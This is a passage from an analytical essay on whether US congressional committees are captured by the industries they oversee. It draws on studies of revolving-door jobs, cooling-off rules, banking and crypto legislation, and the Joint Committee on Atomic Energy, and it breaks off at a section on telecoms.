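Leaving for a better job doesn't show that a senator did anything for the new employer. In *How Do Members of Congress React to the Potential of Lucrative Private Sector Employment?* (ProMarket, 2020), Egerod summarizes his dissertation research on senators' conduct. In their last two years, senators who took private jobs began voting more moderately, while those who retired completely became more extreme. Before leaving, those who took private jobs also introduced more bills and earned higher scores from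 the US Chamber of Commerce, the main business lobby. Their future employers' share prices rose in the days after the senators sponsored new bills.

These results come closer than any others to showing that future jobs affect decisions, but they are still ambiguous. A senator who plans to leave no longer needs voters' support and may vote as he always wanted to, and companies may then hire the senators who favor business. Egerod notes that the share price results can't show whether a senator was helping one employer or business in general. The changes were also concentrated among senators who had achieved little in office. He doesn't think the changes reflect corrupt bargains, and he sees some benefit in the extra effort and moderation. Shepherd and You found no discernible change in legislative output among members who later became lobbyists. However, they counted only registered lobbyists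 and measured only output, so they could have missed a change in how members voted.

Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture also requires the industry to intend the effect. An industry that hires former senators for their contacts may change how sitting senators behave without intending to.

### Members with a second job

In most democracies, members don't have to leave office to work for a company. Between 20% and 30% of members of the UK House of Commons had private jobs in 2010–16. *Parliamentary Positions and Politicians' Private Sector Earnings* (Weschle, 2021) uses members' declared income to test whether influential posts raised their outside earnings. It compares each member's earnings before, during and after holding a post, which removes fixed differences between members such as a talent for business. Members' outside earnings didn't rise while they held influential posts. They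 rose soon after members left those posts, but mainly for former cabinet ministers. The Maxwell School's *Weschle Quoted in Sky News on Income of Members of Parliament* (2021) reports that ministers' earnings rose more than six-fold from before to after their time in the cabinet.

Sitting on or chairing a Commons committee seems to have little effect on what companies will pay a politician. This fits the limited powers of those committees, and it is weaker evidence about committees in Congress. The increase in pay after politicians leave the cabinet may not all be payment for influence, mainly because they also have more free time then and perhaps a reason to start another career.

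Eggers and Hainmueller (2009), in *MPs for Sale?*, compared the estates left by MPs with those left by candidates who had narrowly lost. Serving in Parliament almost doubled the wealth of Conservative members, largely through outside jobs, but brought Labour members no discernible gain.

Weschle (2024), in *Politicians' Private Sector Jobs and Parliamentary Behavior*, tested whether the jobs change what members do. Using difference-in-differences, he found that Conservative members, who earn most of the outside income, asked 60% more written questions while they held a private job. The government must answer written questions, so they could be an easy way to get information for an employer. Members with jobs also changed how they voted, but only slightly. Ganly, Lehner and colleagues (2025), who reproduced the results from his data and code in *Replication Report*, found a 0.2% rise in Conservative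 members' likelihood of rebelling against their party. The method can't fully rule out that a member took a job and became more active for the same reason, such as losing a post that took up most of her time.

### Cooling-off rules

Former senators must wait two years before lobbying Congress, and former House members must wait one. The Honest Leadership and Open Government Act of 2007 tightened the rules for senior staff. For a year after leaving, House staff paid at least 75% of a member's salary may not lobby their former office or committee, and Senate staff at that level may not lobby any Senate office. These cooling-off rules restrict only lobbying contacts, so a former chief of staff can join a lobbying firm the next day and tell her new colleagues whom to call.

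Staff have adapted to the salary threshold that triggers lobbying restrictions. In *Sorting for K Street*, Wirsching examined pay records for all congressional staff from 2001 to 2016 and found that salaries cluster below the threshold, which keeps staffers' lobbying options open. This is some of the clearest evidence that future jobs affect people who are still in Congress, though it concerns their pay and not their work on bills. The number of staffers registering as lobbyists for the first time also jumped in 2007. Shepherd and You suggest that many left early to avoid the new rules, and that some expected tougher ones after the 2008 election.

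The states offer a better test because they adopted their rules at different times. By December 2025, forty states had some restriction, and ten, including Texas and Illinois, had none. Fisman and colleagues used data on legislators from 1968 to 2022 to compare states that had adopted a law with states that adopted one later or never did. Since 2006, when lobbying records became available for every state, about 12% of state legislators have eventually become lobbyists.

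| Outcome | Average before or without a law | Change after a law |
|---|---|---|
| Former legislator registers as a lobbyist within one year | 6.1% | −3.9 points |
| Former legislator registers within two years | 9.4% | −5.4 points |
| Number of new candidates entering | 0.92 | −0.14 |
| Incumbent runs for reelection | 78% | +3.7 points |
| Incumbent wins | 73% | +4.4 points |
| Candidate runs unopposed | 31% | +9.4 points |

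The laws reduced lobbying by former legislators and did more than delay it by a year. If everyone had waited out a one-year ban, the two-year figure would have recovered, although some states' bans last longer. The main weakness is that only registered lobbying is visible. Federal law, for example, requires registration only from people who spend more than 20% of their working time on lobbying, and some former staffers who should register don't. Some of the apparent decline may come from former legislators who give advice without registering.

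The laws also had drawbacks. Fewer people ran for office, and the drop was steepest among independents and moderates. Fisman and colleagues explain this with a model in which people with strong ideological motives run regardless of what they will earn later, while moderates care more about their careers. Incumbents stayed longer because leaving was less attractive. The evidence on candidates' quality was mixed, though a study of local officials in Italy found that restrictions led to better-educated politicians.

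Fisman and colleagues didn't measure whether the laws changed legislation. The closest evidence they cite is about other officials. Brancaccio and Kang (2025) studied state rules that limited which jobs municipal bond officials could take later, and found that the bonds became less complex, which is consistent with underwriters having less influence. An earlier study of utility regulators found limited effects on electricity prices.

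Cooling-off rules delay lobbying by former members and staff so that their contacts weaken. A year may be long enough where staff turn over quickly, but less so on a specialist committee where the same members and aides handle the same industry for a decade. A longer wait would weaken these contacts further. It would also make lobbying jobs less attractive to people still in office, and public service less attractive to anyone who expects to need another career.

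## Did the banking committees serve the banks?

The House Financial Services Committee and the Senate Banking Committee write most US banking law. The banking industry gives heavily to campaigns, hires former congressional staff and understands its products far better than most legislators do. If specialist committees tend toward capture, these two should show it. Yet they have produced some of the toughest financial laws in US history, as well as a bill that a bank's lobbyists largely drafted.

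### A seat that helps members raise money

Members of both parties want seats on the House Financial Services Committee partly because banks, insurers and real estate firms have business before it and can donate to their campaigns. First-term members from closely divided districts need that money most. After Democrats gained House seats in 2006 and 2008, their leaders put many such members on the committee, which had 71 members by 2009. Republican leaders did much the same after their party won the House in 2010.

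A new member whom party leaders put on a banking committee to raise money may know little about banking and have no prior loyalty to banks. She relies on donors but has more to fear from angry voters than a member with a safe seat, so her votes may depend a good deal on whether the public is paying attention.

### Votes before and during the 2008 crisis

In the best-known study of money from the financial industry in this period, *The Political Economy of the US Mortgage Default Crisis*, Mian, Sufi and Trebbi (2010) examined House votes on two laws. The first, in July 2008, offered up to $300 billion in federal insurance for renegotiated mortgages. The second, the October bank rescue, let the Treasury spend up to $700 billion on troubled assets. The House rejected the rescue by 228 to 205 on September 29, and share prices fell sharply. Four days later the House passed a revised version by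 263 to 171, after 58 members switched from no to yes.

Members who received more money from the finance industry were more likely to vote for the rescue. In Mian, Sufi and Trebbi's 2008 draft, members who received about six times as much per election cycle (one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale) were 10 percentage points more likely to support it. The link held after the researchers adjusted for ideology, district demographics and the share of constituents who worked in finance. Among members who first voted no, those with more finance money were also more likely to switch to yes, though this was clear only for Democrats.

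In a 2009 draft, Mian and colleagues found that past donations predicted the votes of members who were running for reelection, but not those of retiring members, who no longer needed campaign money. This suggests that the link between donations and votes wasn't entirely due to donors backing members who already agreed with them. The comparison is rough, however, because only a few dozen members were retiring.

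The committee seat itself made little difference. Financial Services members were 6 to 10 points less likely to support the rescue than similar colleagues who had received similar sums from the finance industry, but the gap was not statistically significant. This comparison leaves out any effect the seat had by attracting donations. In the model with the 6-point gap, doubling a member's finance donations was associated with about 5 points more support, so if a seat doubled those donations, committee members would have voted much like everyone else.

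Republicans were the only party to split over the July housing law, and campaign contributions from the financial industry made no clear difference to how they voted. They responded to voters instead. A one-standard-deviation rise in a district's mortgage default rate made its Republican member 12.6 percentage points more likely to vote yes.

The rescue is a poor example of capture, despite its size. The industry lobbied hard for it, but the financial system was failing, and the Treasury recovered more from the banks than it had invested in them. Critics had good reason to want stricter terms, but it's hard to show that the committee led the House away from the public interest when its members were no keener on the bill than other representatives.

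The evidence of industry influence looks stronger for the years before the financial crisis. *Wall Street, Capitol Hill, and K Street* (Igan and Mishra 2014) examines the industry's lobbying, donations and personal connections from 1999 to 2006. Legislators were more likely to switch their position in favor of deregulation when the industry spent more on lobbying and when its lobbyists had connections to them. An earlier summary, *Making Friends* (Igan and Mishra 2011), reports that bills the industry considered unfavorable were far less likely to pass than bills to deregulate finance.

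Carpenter and Moss use the term "corrosive capture" for blocking unwanted rules in this way. But Republicans controlled the House throughout those years and the Senate for most of them, and many opposed new regulation on principle. Lobbyists may also have concentrated on legislators who were already wavering. The study covers Congress as a whole, so it can't show whether the committees were to blame.

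Igan, Mishra and Tressel (2009) found in *A Fistful of Dollars* that lenders that lobbied on mortgage issues made larger loans relative to borrowers' incomes, securitized more of their loans and expanded faster than other lenders. Delinquency rates later rose more in the areas where the lobbying lenders had grown fastest, and their share prices fell more during key events of the crisis. These lenders seem to have wanted freedom to take risks that turned out badly for the public. It's also possible that the most optimistic lenders both lobbied more and lent more recklessly, and that their lobbying didn't change any rules.

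Industry and voters sometimes wanted the same thing. Mian, Sufi and Trebbi (2013) found in *The Political Economy of the Subprime Mortgage Credit Expansion* that from 2002 mortgage companies increasingly donated to House members whose districts had many subprime borrowers, people with weak credit records. Both the donations and the share of such borrowers increasingly predicted votes on housing bills. A member who voted for easier credit could therefore have been serving her donors, her constituents or both.

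### The bill that Citigroup helped to write

The clearest case of industry influence on these committees concerns derivatives, contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or a loan. Section 716 of the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act required banks with federal deposit insurance to move some of their trade in swaps, a common type of derivative, into separate companies that couldn't draw on federal support. The rule was meant to keep taxpayers from backing risky trades. H.R. 992, the *Swaps Regulatory Improvement Act* of 2013, would have let banks keep nearly all of that business, moving out only certain swaps based on bundled loans and similar assets, the kind of swap that brought down the insurer AIG.

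In May 2013 the New York Times examined emails between lobbyists and legislators and found that Citigroup's recommendations appeared in more than 70 of the bill's 85 lines, as MapLight's *House to Vote on Derivatives Bill That Was Written by Citigroup Lobbyists* recounts. The committee had copied two important paragraphs almost word for word, changing two words to make them plural, according to The Week's *Is Wall Street literally writing America's laws now?*

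By then both House committees with jurisdiction had approved the bill. The Agriculture Committee, which shares responsibility for derivatives, had voted 31–14 for it, according to its *Roll Call #1*. The Financial Services Committee approved it 53–6 on May 7. *Swap push-out reform bill passes committee despite Waters opposition* reports that Maxine Waters, the committee's senior Democrat, surprised Republicans by withdrawing her support at the markup. Most of her Democratic colleagues voted for it anyway.

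The bill reached the House floor on October 30, after months of bad publicity. The White House opposed it in the Office of Management and Budget's *Statement of Administration Policy* (2013), but the House passed it 292 to 122, with most Democrats voting no. Americans for Financial Reform, which campaigned against the bill, welcomed the result as much better than the committee vote and said a "backroom deal" had become uncomfortable for the members who made it.

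| Vote on H.R. 992 | Yes | No | Share voting no |
|---|---|---|---|
| House Agriculture Committee, before the Times report | 31 | 14 | 31% |
| House Financial Services Committee, before the Times report | 53 | 6 | 10% |
| Full House, after the Times report | 292 | 122 | 29% |

Publicity may explain why opposition rose between May and October, but it can't explain why the Agriculture Committee already opposed the bill before the story broke, as strongly as the full House later did. Financial Services was the unusual committee, because its members were noticeably friendlier to the banks on this bill than the full House was. One would expect this if the industry had concentrated its efforts on that committee or if sympathetic members had sought seats on it.

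The Senate Banking Committee received the House bill and a matching Senate bill but never voted on either. The banks then bypassed the committee. In December 2014 congressional leaders included almost the same change to Section 716 in a spending bill that the government needed to stay open. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat on the Banking Committee, urged the House to reject the provision. The House passed the spending bill 219 to 206, the Senate passed it 56 to 40, and President Obama signed it, although his administration had opposed H.R. 992. The banks got most of what they wanted about a year and a half after the press had exposed how the bill came about.

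H.R. 992 meets two of Carpenter and Moss's three conditions unusually well, since the industry acted deliberately and the substance of its text became law. The third condition, that the policy works against the public interest, is harder to establish. Supporters argued in a *Legislative Bulletin* (2013) that the bill would put US banks on an equal footing with foreign banks' uninsured branches. Ben Bernanke, then chair of the Federal Reserve, had doubted that Section 716 made banking safer, and the Congressional Budget Office noted that the existing rule affected only a small percentage of contracts. The House also backed the bill by more than two to one, which matters if the public interest is measured by what majorities choose.

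One bill also can't show a pattern, but other evidence suggests that it was not an isolated case. *Fifty Shades of Green* (Ferguson, Jorgensen and Chen, 2017) examines repeated House votes on measures to weaken Dodd-Frank and counts money from outside groups and parties that earlier research had missed. For every $100,000 that a Democrat received from finance, the odds of breaking with the party to support such a measure rose by 13.9%. As with similar estimates, this may partly reflect donors' choices about whom to support.

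### When the same committees turned on the banks

In January 1933 the Senate Committee on Banking and Currency, now the Banking Committee, hired Ferdinand Pecora, a former New York prosecutor, to run an inquiry into Wall Street that had made little progress. Pecora subpoenaed banks' internal records before questioning their executives. Charles Mitchell, who led National City Bank, a predecessor of Citigroup, admitted selling shares to his wife at a loss to avoid income tax and resigned within a week. J. P. Morgan Jr. told Pecora that he had paid no US income tax in 1931 or 1932.

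Congress passed the Securities Act and the Glass-Steagall Act in 1933, and in 1934 it created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to regulate the stock market. Glass-Steagall separated ordinary banking from most securities business, which ended a profitable line of business for several large banks. The industry did not oppose every part of these laws. Winthrop Aldrich of Chase National Bank publicly backed the separation, and small banks gained from federal deposit insurance. But a captured committee would be unlikely to have held the hearings that made the laws so popular.

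Dodd-Frank followed a similar crisis. It created a consumer protection bureau, limited banks' trading on their own account and pushed many derivatives into clearinghouses, which stand between buyer and seller in case one defaults. House Financial Services approved its derivatives bill on October 15, 2009, and House Agriculture approved a competing one six days later, according to Goodwin's *Proposals for Broad Regulation of Derivatives Markets Emerge in Congress* (2009). Blanche Lincoln, who chaired the Senate Agriculture Committee and was facing a difficult primary, proposed the Section 716 rule that Citigroup later attacked.

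Banks were trying hard to influence the Financial Services Committee at the time. *The Politics of Foreclosures* (Agarwal, Amromin and colleagues, 2018) found that in 2009–10 lenders started foreclosures on overdue mortgages about half a month later in committee members' districts than elsewhere, although borrowers there were just as likely to fall behind. The delay cost lenders roughly ten times as much as the PACs of the largest mortgage companies gave those members. Lenders may have been doing the members a favor, or members may have been pressing them on behalf of constituents. Either way, the committee approved a law that most large banks disliked.

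The industry did win concessions. Representative John Campbell, a California Republican and former car dealer, persuaded the Financial Services Committee to exempt most car dealers from the new consumer bureau, and the final law kept the exemption. The New Republic's *A Wasted Crisis?* argues that Democrats did little to change Wall Street despite broad public support for reform, and blames the industry's power, the complexity of the subject and the complicity of leading Democrats. By that account, voters would have chosen a stronger law than Dodd-Frank. But Dodd-Frank was still much stricter than the rules it replaced, so any industry influence amounted to weak capture at most.

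The main difference between these episodes and H.R. 992 was public attention. In 1933 and 2009 millions of people had lost savings, jobs or homes, and a member who visibly sided with banks risked losing the next election. In 2013 few voters had heard of Section 716. But the crises also helped Democrats win large majorities in 1932 and 2008, and both times Democratic chairs wanted new rules, so it is hard to separate the effect of attention from the effect of party. Party alone doesn't explain the committee's change of attitude after the crisis faded, though, because most Democrats on Financial Services voted for H.R. 992.

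### Cryptocurrency and the choice of committee

Cryptocurrency firms have had an unusual chance to influence which committees oversee them. The banking committees oversee the SEC. Under President Biden, the SEC treated many crypto tokens as securities, which requires their sellers to make extensive disclosures. The agency has been much friendlier to the industry under President Trump, but a later administration could reverse that. The agriculture committees oversee the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), because futures contracts began with crops. Many in the industry have preferred the CFTC, which is a much smaller agency. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the crypto exchange FTX, backed a Senate Agriculture Committee bill to give the CFTC more control over crypto. FTX collapsed that November, with billions of dollars of customers' money missing.

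The Digital Asset Market Clarity Act would divide oversight of crypto between the two agencies, with the CFTC getting most of it. Critics say the industry wanted the smaller regulator in order to avoid scrutiny, which industry executives deny, according to NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026). The bill would also make the agriculture committees the main overseers of much of the industry. Farm-state members have few constituents who work in crypto and little reason to study it, so they might rely heavily on what companies tell them. But the firms couldn't avoid the Banking Committee altogether. Its chairman, Tim Scott, released the final Senate text jointly with the Agriculture chairman, John Boozman, and Cynthia Lummis, who leads Banking's digital assets subcommittee, according to Ng's *US Republicans Release Final CLARITY Act Text* (2026).

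The industry also tried to change who ran the Banking Committee. In *The Big Crypto Whiff*, a critical article in a left-leaning magazine, Davis-Diver (2026) says that crypto interests spent $133 million on congressional races in the 2024 cycle. Tens of millions went toward defeating Sherrod Brown, the Ohio Democrat who chaired the committee and was a prominent critic of the industry. Brown lost, but he might have lost without the crypto money, since Donald Trump carried Ohio by about 11 points. Even if Brown had won, Republicans would have taken the chair, because they won enough seats in other states for a Senate majority.

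In 2025 Congress passed the GENIUS Act, which regulates stablecoins, digital tokens meant to hold a steady value against a currency such as the dollar. The Senate majority leader, John Thune, praised its "light-touch approach", according to CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026). The House passed a version of the Clarity Act the same year.

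The Clarity Act then stalled in the Senate. By mid-September 2026 the crypto industry had spent $206 million on the midterm elections, more than any other corporate interest by Davis-Diver's account. On September 15 the bill got 49 of the 60 votes it needed to advance. Every Democrat and four Republicans opposed it. One of the four, Thom Tillis, voted no only for procedural reasons, and the other three were worried about lending by community banks. The bill had put two parts of the financial industry in conflict, because banks feared that stablecoins would draw away deposits.

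A few Democrats had been more favorable in committee. Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona voted for the bill there but said he needed stronger limits on officials who profit from crypto before he could support it on the floor, according to Roll Call's *Crypto bill in limbo as stakeholders ramp up recess efforts* (2026). President Trump and his family have large crypto interests, so the debate over a technical bill on market rules had become a public argument about corruption. As with H.R. 992, the bill met more resistance once it left the committee, but this time public attention came early enough to stop it.

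The industry's intent, one part of the test of capture, is plain in both crypto bills. The GENIUS Act gave the industry much of what it wanted, but a bipartisan majority agreed to it, and it's too early to know whether it has harmed the public. With the Clarity Act, the industry's attempt at influence has so far failed. Lummis was still pressing for the bill in mid-November, according to Daodu (2026), in *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over*. A study by the crypto exchange Bybit and DefiLlama Research found passage before January 3, 2027, possible but unlikely, as Bulusu (2026) reports in *Democratic Senate can't thwart crypto rules but may slow regulatory process*. Democrats will control the Senate from that date and choose the chairs of both committees. If crypto donors behave like the business donors whom Powell and Grimmer tracked, much of their money will move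 to the new majority's members.

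## What happened when one committee oversaw nuclear power?

Banks and crypto firms deal with several committees in Congress, so a company that does badly in one can try another. The nuclear industry dealt mainly with one committee from 1946 to 1977. Congress gave the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which had nine members from each chamber, control over nearly every bill on nuclear weapons and nuclear power. It is the closest American precedent for putting a new and dangerous technology under a single committee. Critics came to see it as a promoter of the nuclear industry, but there was hardly an industry to capture it at first, because private companies could not legally own a reactor.

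### How the committee got its powers

After the atomic bombings of Japan in August 1945, the War Department drafted a bill that would have left atomic energy largely under military control. Atomic scientists protested, and the Senate set up a special committee under Brien McMahon, a first-term Democrat from Connecticut, to study the subject. His bill, which President Truman signed on August 1, 1946, created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to make nuclear weapons and develop peaceful uses of the atom. Mazuzan and Walker (1984) recount in *Controlling the Atom* that the law also gave the government a monopoly on fissionable materials and the plants that made or used them. Some of the most conservative members of Congress supported the monopoly.

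Other members of Congress disliked giving so much power to five commissioners, which may be why they accepted a strong joint committee to oversee the commissioners. Members barely discussed the committee on the floor, according to *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, a 2004 Congressional Research Service report on whether Congress should copy the model to oversee intelligence. The committee became the only permanent joint committee of modern times with power over bills.

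| | Joint Committee on Atomic Energy | Ordinary standing committee |
|---|---|---|
| Bills | All bills mainly about atomic energy, in both chambers | Bills in one chamber, often shared with other committees |
| House–Senate differences | Its own members settled them | Negotiators from each chamber settle them |
| Information | The AEC had a legal duty to keep it "fully and currently informed" | Usually has to ask, and then subpoena |
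| Agency decisions | The AEC had to submit some decisions and wait, often 30 or 45 days | Few comparable waiting periods |
| Staff | About 20 | At most 10 under a 1946 law, except on Appropriations |

The committee came to use these powers gradually. Harold Green and Allen Rosenthal, who published a study of it in 1961 and the book *Government of the atom* (1963), describe it as fairly passive until late 1949, when it began pressing the AEC to expand its programs. In the mid-1950s its members fought with the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, who refused to share information he considered confidential advice to the president. Strauss declined another term in 1958. His successor, John McCone, won confirmation only after assuring the committee that he shared its view of how to run the agency.

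By then the committee was making policy alongside the AEC. It seldom had to block a decision, because the agency consulted it beforehand. Craig Hosmer, a California Republican on the committee, complained in 1960 that the two bodies had only a "shadowy and blurred understanding" of which decided what. When the committee was united, Congress almost always followed it, even against the president's wishes. Between 1958 and 1977 only four of the AEC's annual authorization bills needed a conference to reconcile House and Senate versions. Green and Rosenthal saw a drawback in this, since both chambers received one finished product and had little chance to compare alternatives.

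### Expertise the rest of Congress couldn't use

The committee was probably as expert as a congressional committee can be. A seat did not count toward the Senate's limits on committee assignments, so senators could keep it without giving up another, and turnover was low. Chet Holifield of California and Melvin Price of Illinois joined in 1946. They were still members in 1974, when Price was chairman, according to the committee's handbook on its own work (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1974).

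Much of what these members knew was secret, and from 1954 the committee could classify information itself. Senator Stuart Symington, a Missouri Democrat, had served on the Armed Services Committee for 18 years without learning how many atomic weapons the military had or where it kept them. He found out only after joining the joint committee in 1971. Many members of Congress still felt poorly informed about nuclear weapons a few years later, according to a White House file in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, and a bill required the committee to send them annual reports.

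In Gilligan and Krehbiel's model, a chamber tolerates a biased committee because it learns from the committee's reports. On nuclear power, the chambers received recommendations but little of the knowledge behind them, and few members cared enough about the subject to object. The public knew even less. The committee held most of its early sessions in private, although by 1974 most of its hearings were public.

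### Promoter and watchdog

In 1954 Congress allowed private companies to own reactors and told the AEC both to encourage them and to protect the public from radiation. The joint committee had a similar conflict. Its 1974 handbook describes its "watchdog" function as making sure that "adequate progress is being made" and that the government spent public money well. That passage does not mention safety. The handbook also lists programs the committee had "expedited and supported", including the hydrogen bomb, nuclear submarines and ships, commercial power and the breeder reactor, which makes more nuclear fuel than it uses. Green and Rosenthal considered the committee's "positive sense of mission" its essential feature.

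The members' home states help explain this attitude. In 1974, seven of the 18 came from Washington, New Mexico, Idaho, Nevada and Tennessee, which had large AEC laboratories, factories or test sites. Those five states held only 30 of the 535 seats in Congress. The pattern fits the distributive theory, which holds that members seek seats on the committees that matter most to their constituents. However, the jobs were mostly at federal sites, so these members had reason to defend the government's nuclear program whether or not any private company lobbied them.

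The committee helped the industry most through the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, named after two of its members. The act capped total liability for a reactor accident at $560 million, of which the government would pay up to $500 million. Companies had said they would not build reactors without such protection. A study for the AEC that year estimated that the worst accident could cause $7 billion in property damage. The law guaranteed accident victims a source of compensation, but it also moved most of the risk from companies to taxpayers and victims.

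The committee's leaders could also be stricter than the agency. In 1956 the AEC let a group of companies start building an experimental breeder reactor near Detroit, although its own safety advisers doubted there was enough information to show it would be safe. Senator Clinton Anderson, then the committee's chairman, and Holifield objected. The 1957 act required the advisers' reports on reactors to be public and made the AEC hold a hearing on each power reactor license. The Detroit reactor had a partial meltdown in 1966, though it did not harm the public.

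### Was the committee captured, or was it leading?

In 1976 Common Cause, a group that campaigns for more accountable government, called the committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry". Many scholars have described something similar. In *Splitting the Uranium Triangle*, Benson (2022) writes that electric utilities, the AEC and the committee did one another favors, which gave all three an interest in keeping things as they were.

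During its first 15 years, however, the committee was usually the one pushing for nuclear development. Green and Rosenthal describe the AEC of the early 1950s as "willing but cautious" and say that the committee urged it to do more. The committee ignored presidential budget ceilings, and from 1957 it used authorization bills to start projects that the administration opposed. They concluded that without the committee, the country would almost certainly have invested much less in atomic energy. *Innovation & Atomic Energy* (Cohen, 1979) describes the commercial nuclear industry as "a product of government research and development".

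The committee's Democrats also fought private utilities on some of the issues that mattered most to the industry. In 1956 Holifield and Senator Albert Gore Sr. of Tennessee proposed that the government build power reactors itself, because they thought private companies were moving too slowly. The utilities opposed the bill, which passed the Senate but failed in the House. Anderson's quarrel with Strauss began partly because Strauss had opposed a plan for the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned utility, to supply electricity to AEC sites. Members of a captured committee would have had little reason to back public power so strongly.

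Carpenter and Moss's test requires evidence that the industry's own actions moved policy away from the public interest. For the 1940s and 1950s that evidence is weak, because committee members wanted nuclear power before there were companies selling it. The outsider whose influence most disturbed Symington was Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's reactor program. This suggests the committee was closer to the government's nuclear programs than to the industry. *Too Dumb to Meter, Part 3*, a book chapter republished by the trade magazine POWER, criticizes the committee for taking too much authority from the executive branch.

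The case for capture is stronger for the late 1960s and 1970s, when utilities had ordered dozens of reactors and had a great deal to lose from stricter rules. But Holifield, Price and others had supported nuclear power for two decades, so lobbyists would mostly have been helping people who already agreed with them, as in Hall and Deardorff's model. It would be hard to tell from the committee's conduct whether the industry had changed anything. Even so, a more skeptical committee might have protected the public better.

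### How the monopoly ended

The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones studied nuclear power and seven other issues, using congressional hearing records, press coverage and other data over many decades. In *The Politics of Disequilibrium* (1991), their plan for the book that became *Agendas and Instability in American Politics*, they call the arrangement for nuclear power a "policy monopoly". Government officials and companies built it while the public was enthusiastic. In 1955, they write, Americans expected nuclear electricity to be "too cheap to meter", but twenty years later they were just as sure that it was dangerous.

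This change in reputation helped other committees claim the subject. Jones, Baumgartner and Talbert followed several issues over time in *The Destruction of Issue Monopolies in Congress*. They found that committees tend to favor one side of an issue, and that other committees take up the issue when people start to see it differently. If nuclear power becomes a question of pollution as well as energy supply, for example, an environment committee has a reason to hold hearings on it. On this account, hearings can turn critical even if no member of the original committee changes their mind.

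The joint committee's monopoly covered only bills, so rival committees could still hold hearings on nuclear power. *Nonlegislative Hearings and Policy Change in Congress*, by Talbert, Jones and Baumgartner, points out that strict rules decide which committee gets a bill, but chairs have much more freedom over hearings that don't concern one. Chairs use these hearings to claim new issues for their committees and to push reluctant committees to act.

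The committee lost control of nuclear policy well before Congress abolished it. Benson finds that regulation began to tighten sharply around 1970. In July 1971 a federal court ruled that the AEC had to prepare its own environmental reviews of proposed reactors. Construction permit reviews averaged 14 months for permits issued before the ruling and 40 months for applications pending at the time. Reviews had already begun to lengthen in the late 1960s, so the ruling was not the only cause.

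The agency's attitude changed too. James Schlesinger, whom President Nixon made AEC chairman in August 1971, told an industry audience that the AEC existed "to serve the public interest" and would not fight the industry's battles. In 1972 the agency opened hearings on emergency cooling systems, which keep a reactor's core from overheating in an accident. The hearings lasted about 18 months and produced more than 20,000 pages of testimony. Critics accused the AEC of intimidating staff who had doubts about safety, and the hearings badly damaged its credibility.

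Congress then took the system apart:

- In October 1974 the House gave its Interior Committee a continuing role in reviewing civilian nuclear programs.
- The same autumn, Congress replaced the AEC with two agencies, so that the one regulating reactors no longer promoted them.
- In the 1976 elections several of the joint committee's longest-serving members retired or lost.
- In January 1977 House Democrats stripped the committee of its power over bills, and in August Congress abolished it.

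After the committee was abolished, five House committees divided up its jurisdiction. Benson, citing the political scientist James Temples, says that the new overseers were less friendly to the industry. But courts, activists, state governments and a president's appointees had already changed how the government regulated reactors while the old committee still controlled nuclear legislation. The committee's abolition therefore looks more like a result of the change than the cause.

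It is harder to say whether the public gained. Benson found that plants whose operating license reviews took 1% longer reported about 0.4% fewer safety incidents per month once running. He adjusted for the reactor's age, its technical features and economic conditions, but warns that his methods can't establish cause. Cohen, in an earlier analysis that Benson summarizes, attributed delays mainly to regulators' uncertainty about safety, not to opponents' procedural tricks. If so, the quick reviews of the 1960s probably passed over questions that needed answers.

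Stricter regulation was one reason reactors became more expensive, along with high interest rates and falling forecasts of electricity demand. By the 1980s nobody was proposing new ones. Utilities that gave up on nuclear power often burned coal instead, and air pollution from coal has killed far more people than nuclear accidents have. The committee's enthusiasm might therefore look better under a cost-benefit test of the public interest than it did to the public in 1977.

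### What depended on the Cold War

Several of the committee's strengths came from state ownership. Its main source of information was an agency that owned the laboratories and the fuel and had a legal duty to report. Where private companies own the technology, as with AI, an agency with the same duty could tell a committee only what it had managed to learn. Cold War secrecy also kept information from rival committees, and that would be hard to repeat for a product that millions of people use.

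The committee also had political advantages that Congress couldn't easily recreate. The same party controlled both chambers throughout the committee's existence. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down the legislative veto, which had let Congress block some executive decisions without passing a law. The legal right to information may not be enough without these advantages. The Congressional Research Service notes that the House and Senate intelligence committees have had the same right to be "fully and currently informed" since the 1970s. Yet in 2004 the 9/11 Commission called congressional oversight of intelligence "dysfunctional."

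Other parts of the case do not depend on secrecy or state ownership. Most legislators will defer to a few colleagues on any subject that is technical and remote from their voters. Legislators who spend twenty years overseeing a technology may come to believe in it and measure their own success by its growth, especially if their districts benefit. And if the only committee with authority over a subject neglects a danger, no other committee can write a bill about it.

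### Oil and gas

Congress oversees oil and gas, a much older and mostly private industry, through ordinary committees. In the Senate, the Energy and Natural Resources Committee, which dates from February 1977, handles oil, gas, coal, nuclear power and federal land. In the House, the main committees are Energy and Commerce and Natural Resources. Companies that sell competing fuels therefore lobby the same members. Environmental groups also have allies on these committees, as Parrott saw among the Democratic staff of Natural Resources.

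Energy committees still attract industry money. But in the state legislatures that Fouirnaies and Hall studied, energy companies raised their donations by only about 15% when a legislator joined an energy committee, a tenth of the insurers' increase. They concentrated on the chairs. In Congress, energy companies' share of the PAC money that Brett Guthrie attracted as chair of Energy and Commerce is hard to isolate because that committee also oversees health care and telecoms.

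Oil and gas companies may need donations less than insurers do, because legislators from producing areas are already friendly to them. Senator Mike Lee, the Republican who chairs the Senate committee, represents Utah, which produces oil. Its senior Democrat, Martin Heinrich, is from New Mexico, which produces more oil than any state except Texas. He would ordinarily take the chair when Democrats gain control of the Senate in January 2027. Heinrich is much more supportive of climate policy than Lee, but both represent states where jobs and the budget depend on drilling. The House twice created select committees on climate change that had no power over bills, so the committees with ties to producing areas kept control of the legislation.

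## How did the commerce committees handle rival telecoms firms?

Telecoms companies often want opposite things from the commerce committees, because letting one firm into a market hurts the firms already there, whereas oil and gas companies mostly want the same things from the energy committees. The House Energy and Commerce Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee write most US law on telephones, television and the internet, and oversee the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). In the 1990s they wrote two major laws while rich companies lobbied hard on opposing sides. If rivalry among firms protects the public from capture, it should have done so in these cases.

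### Cable companies against everyone else

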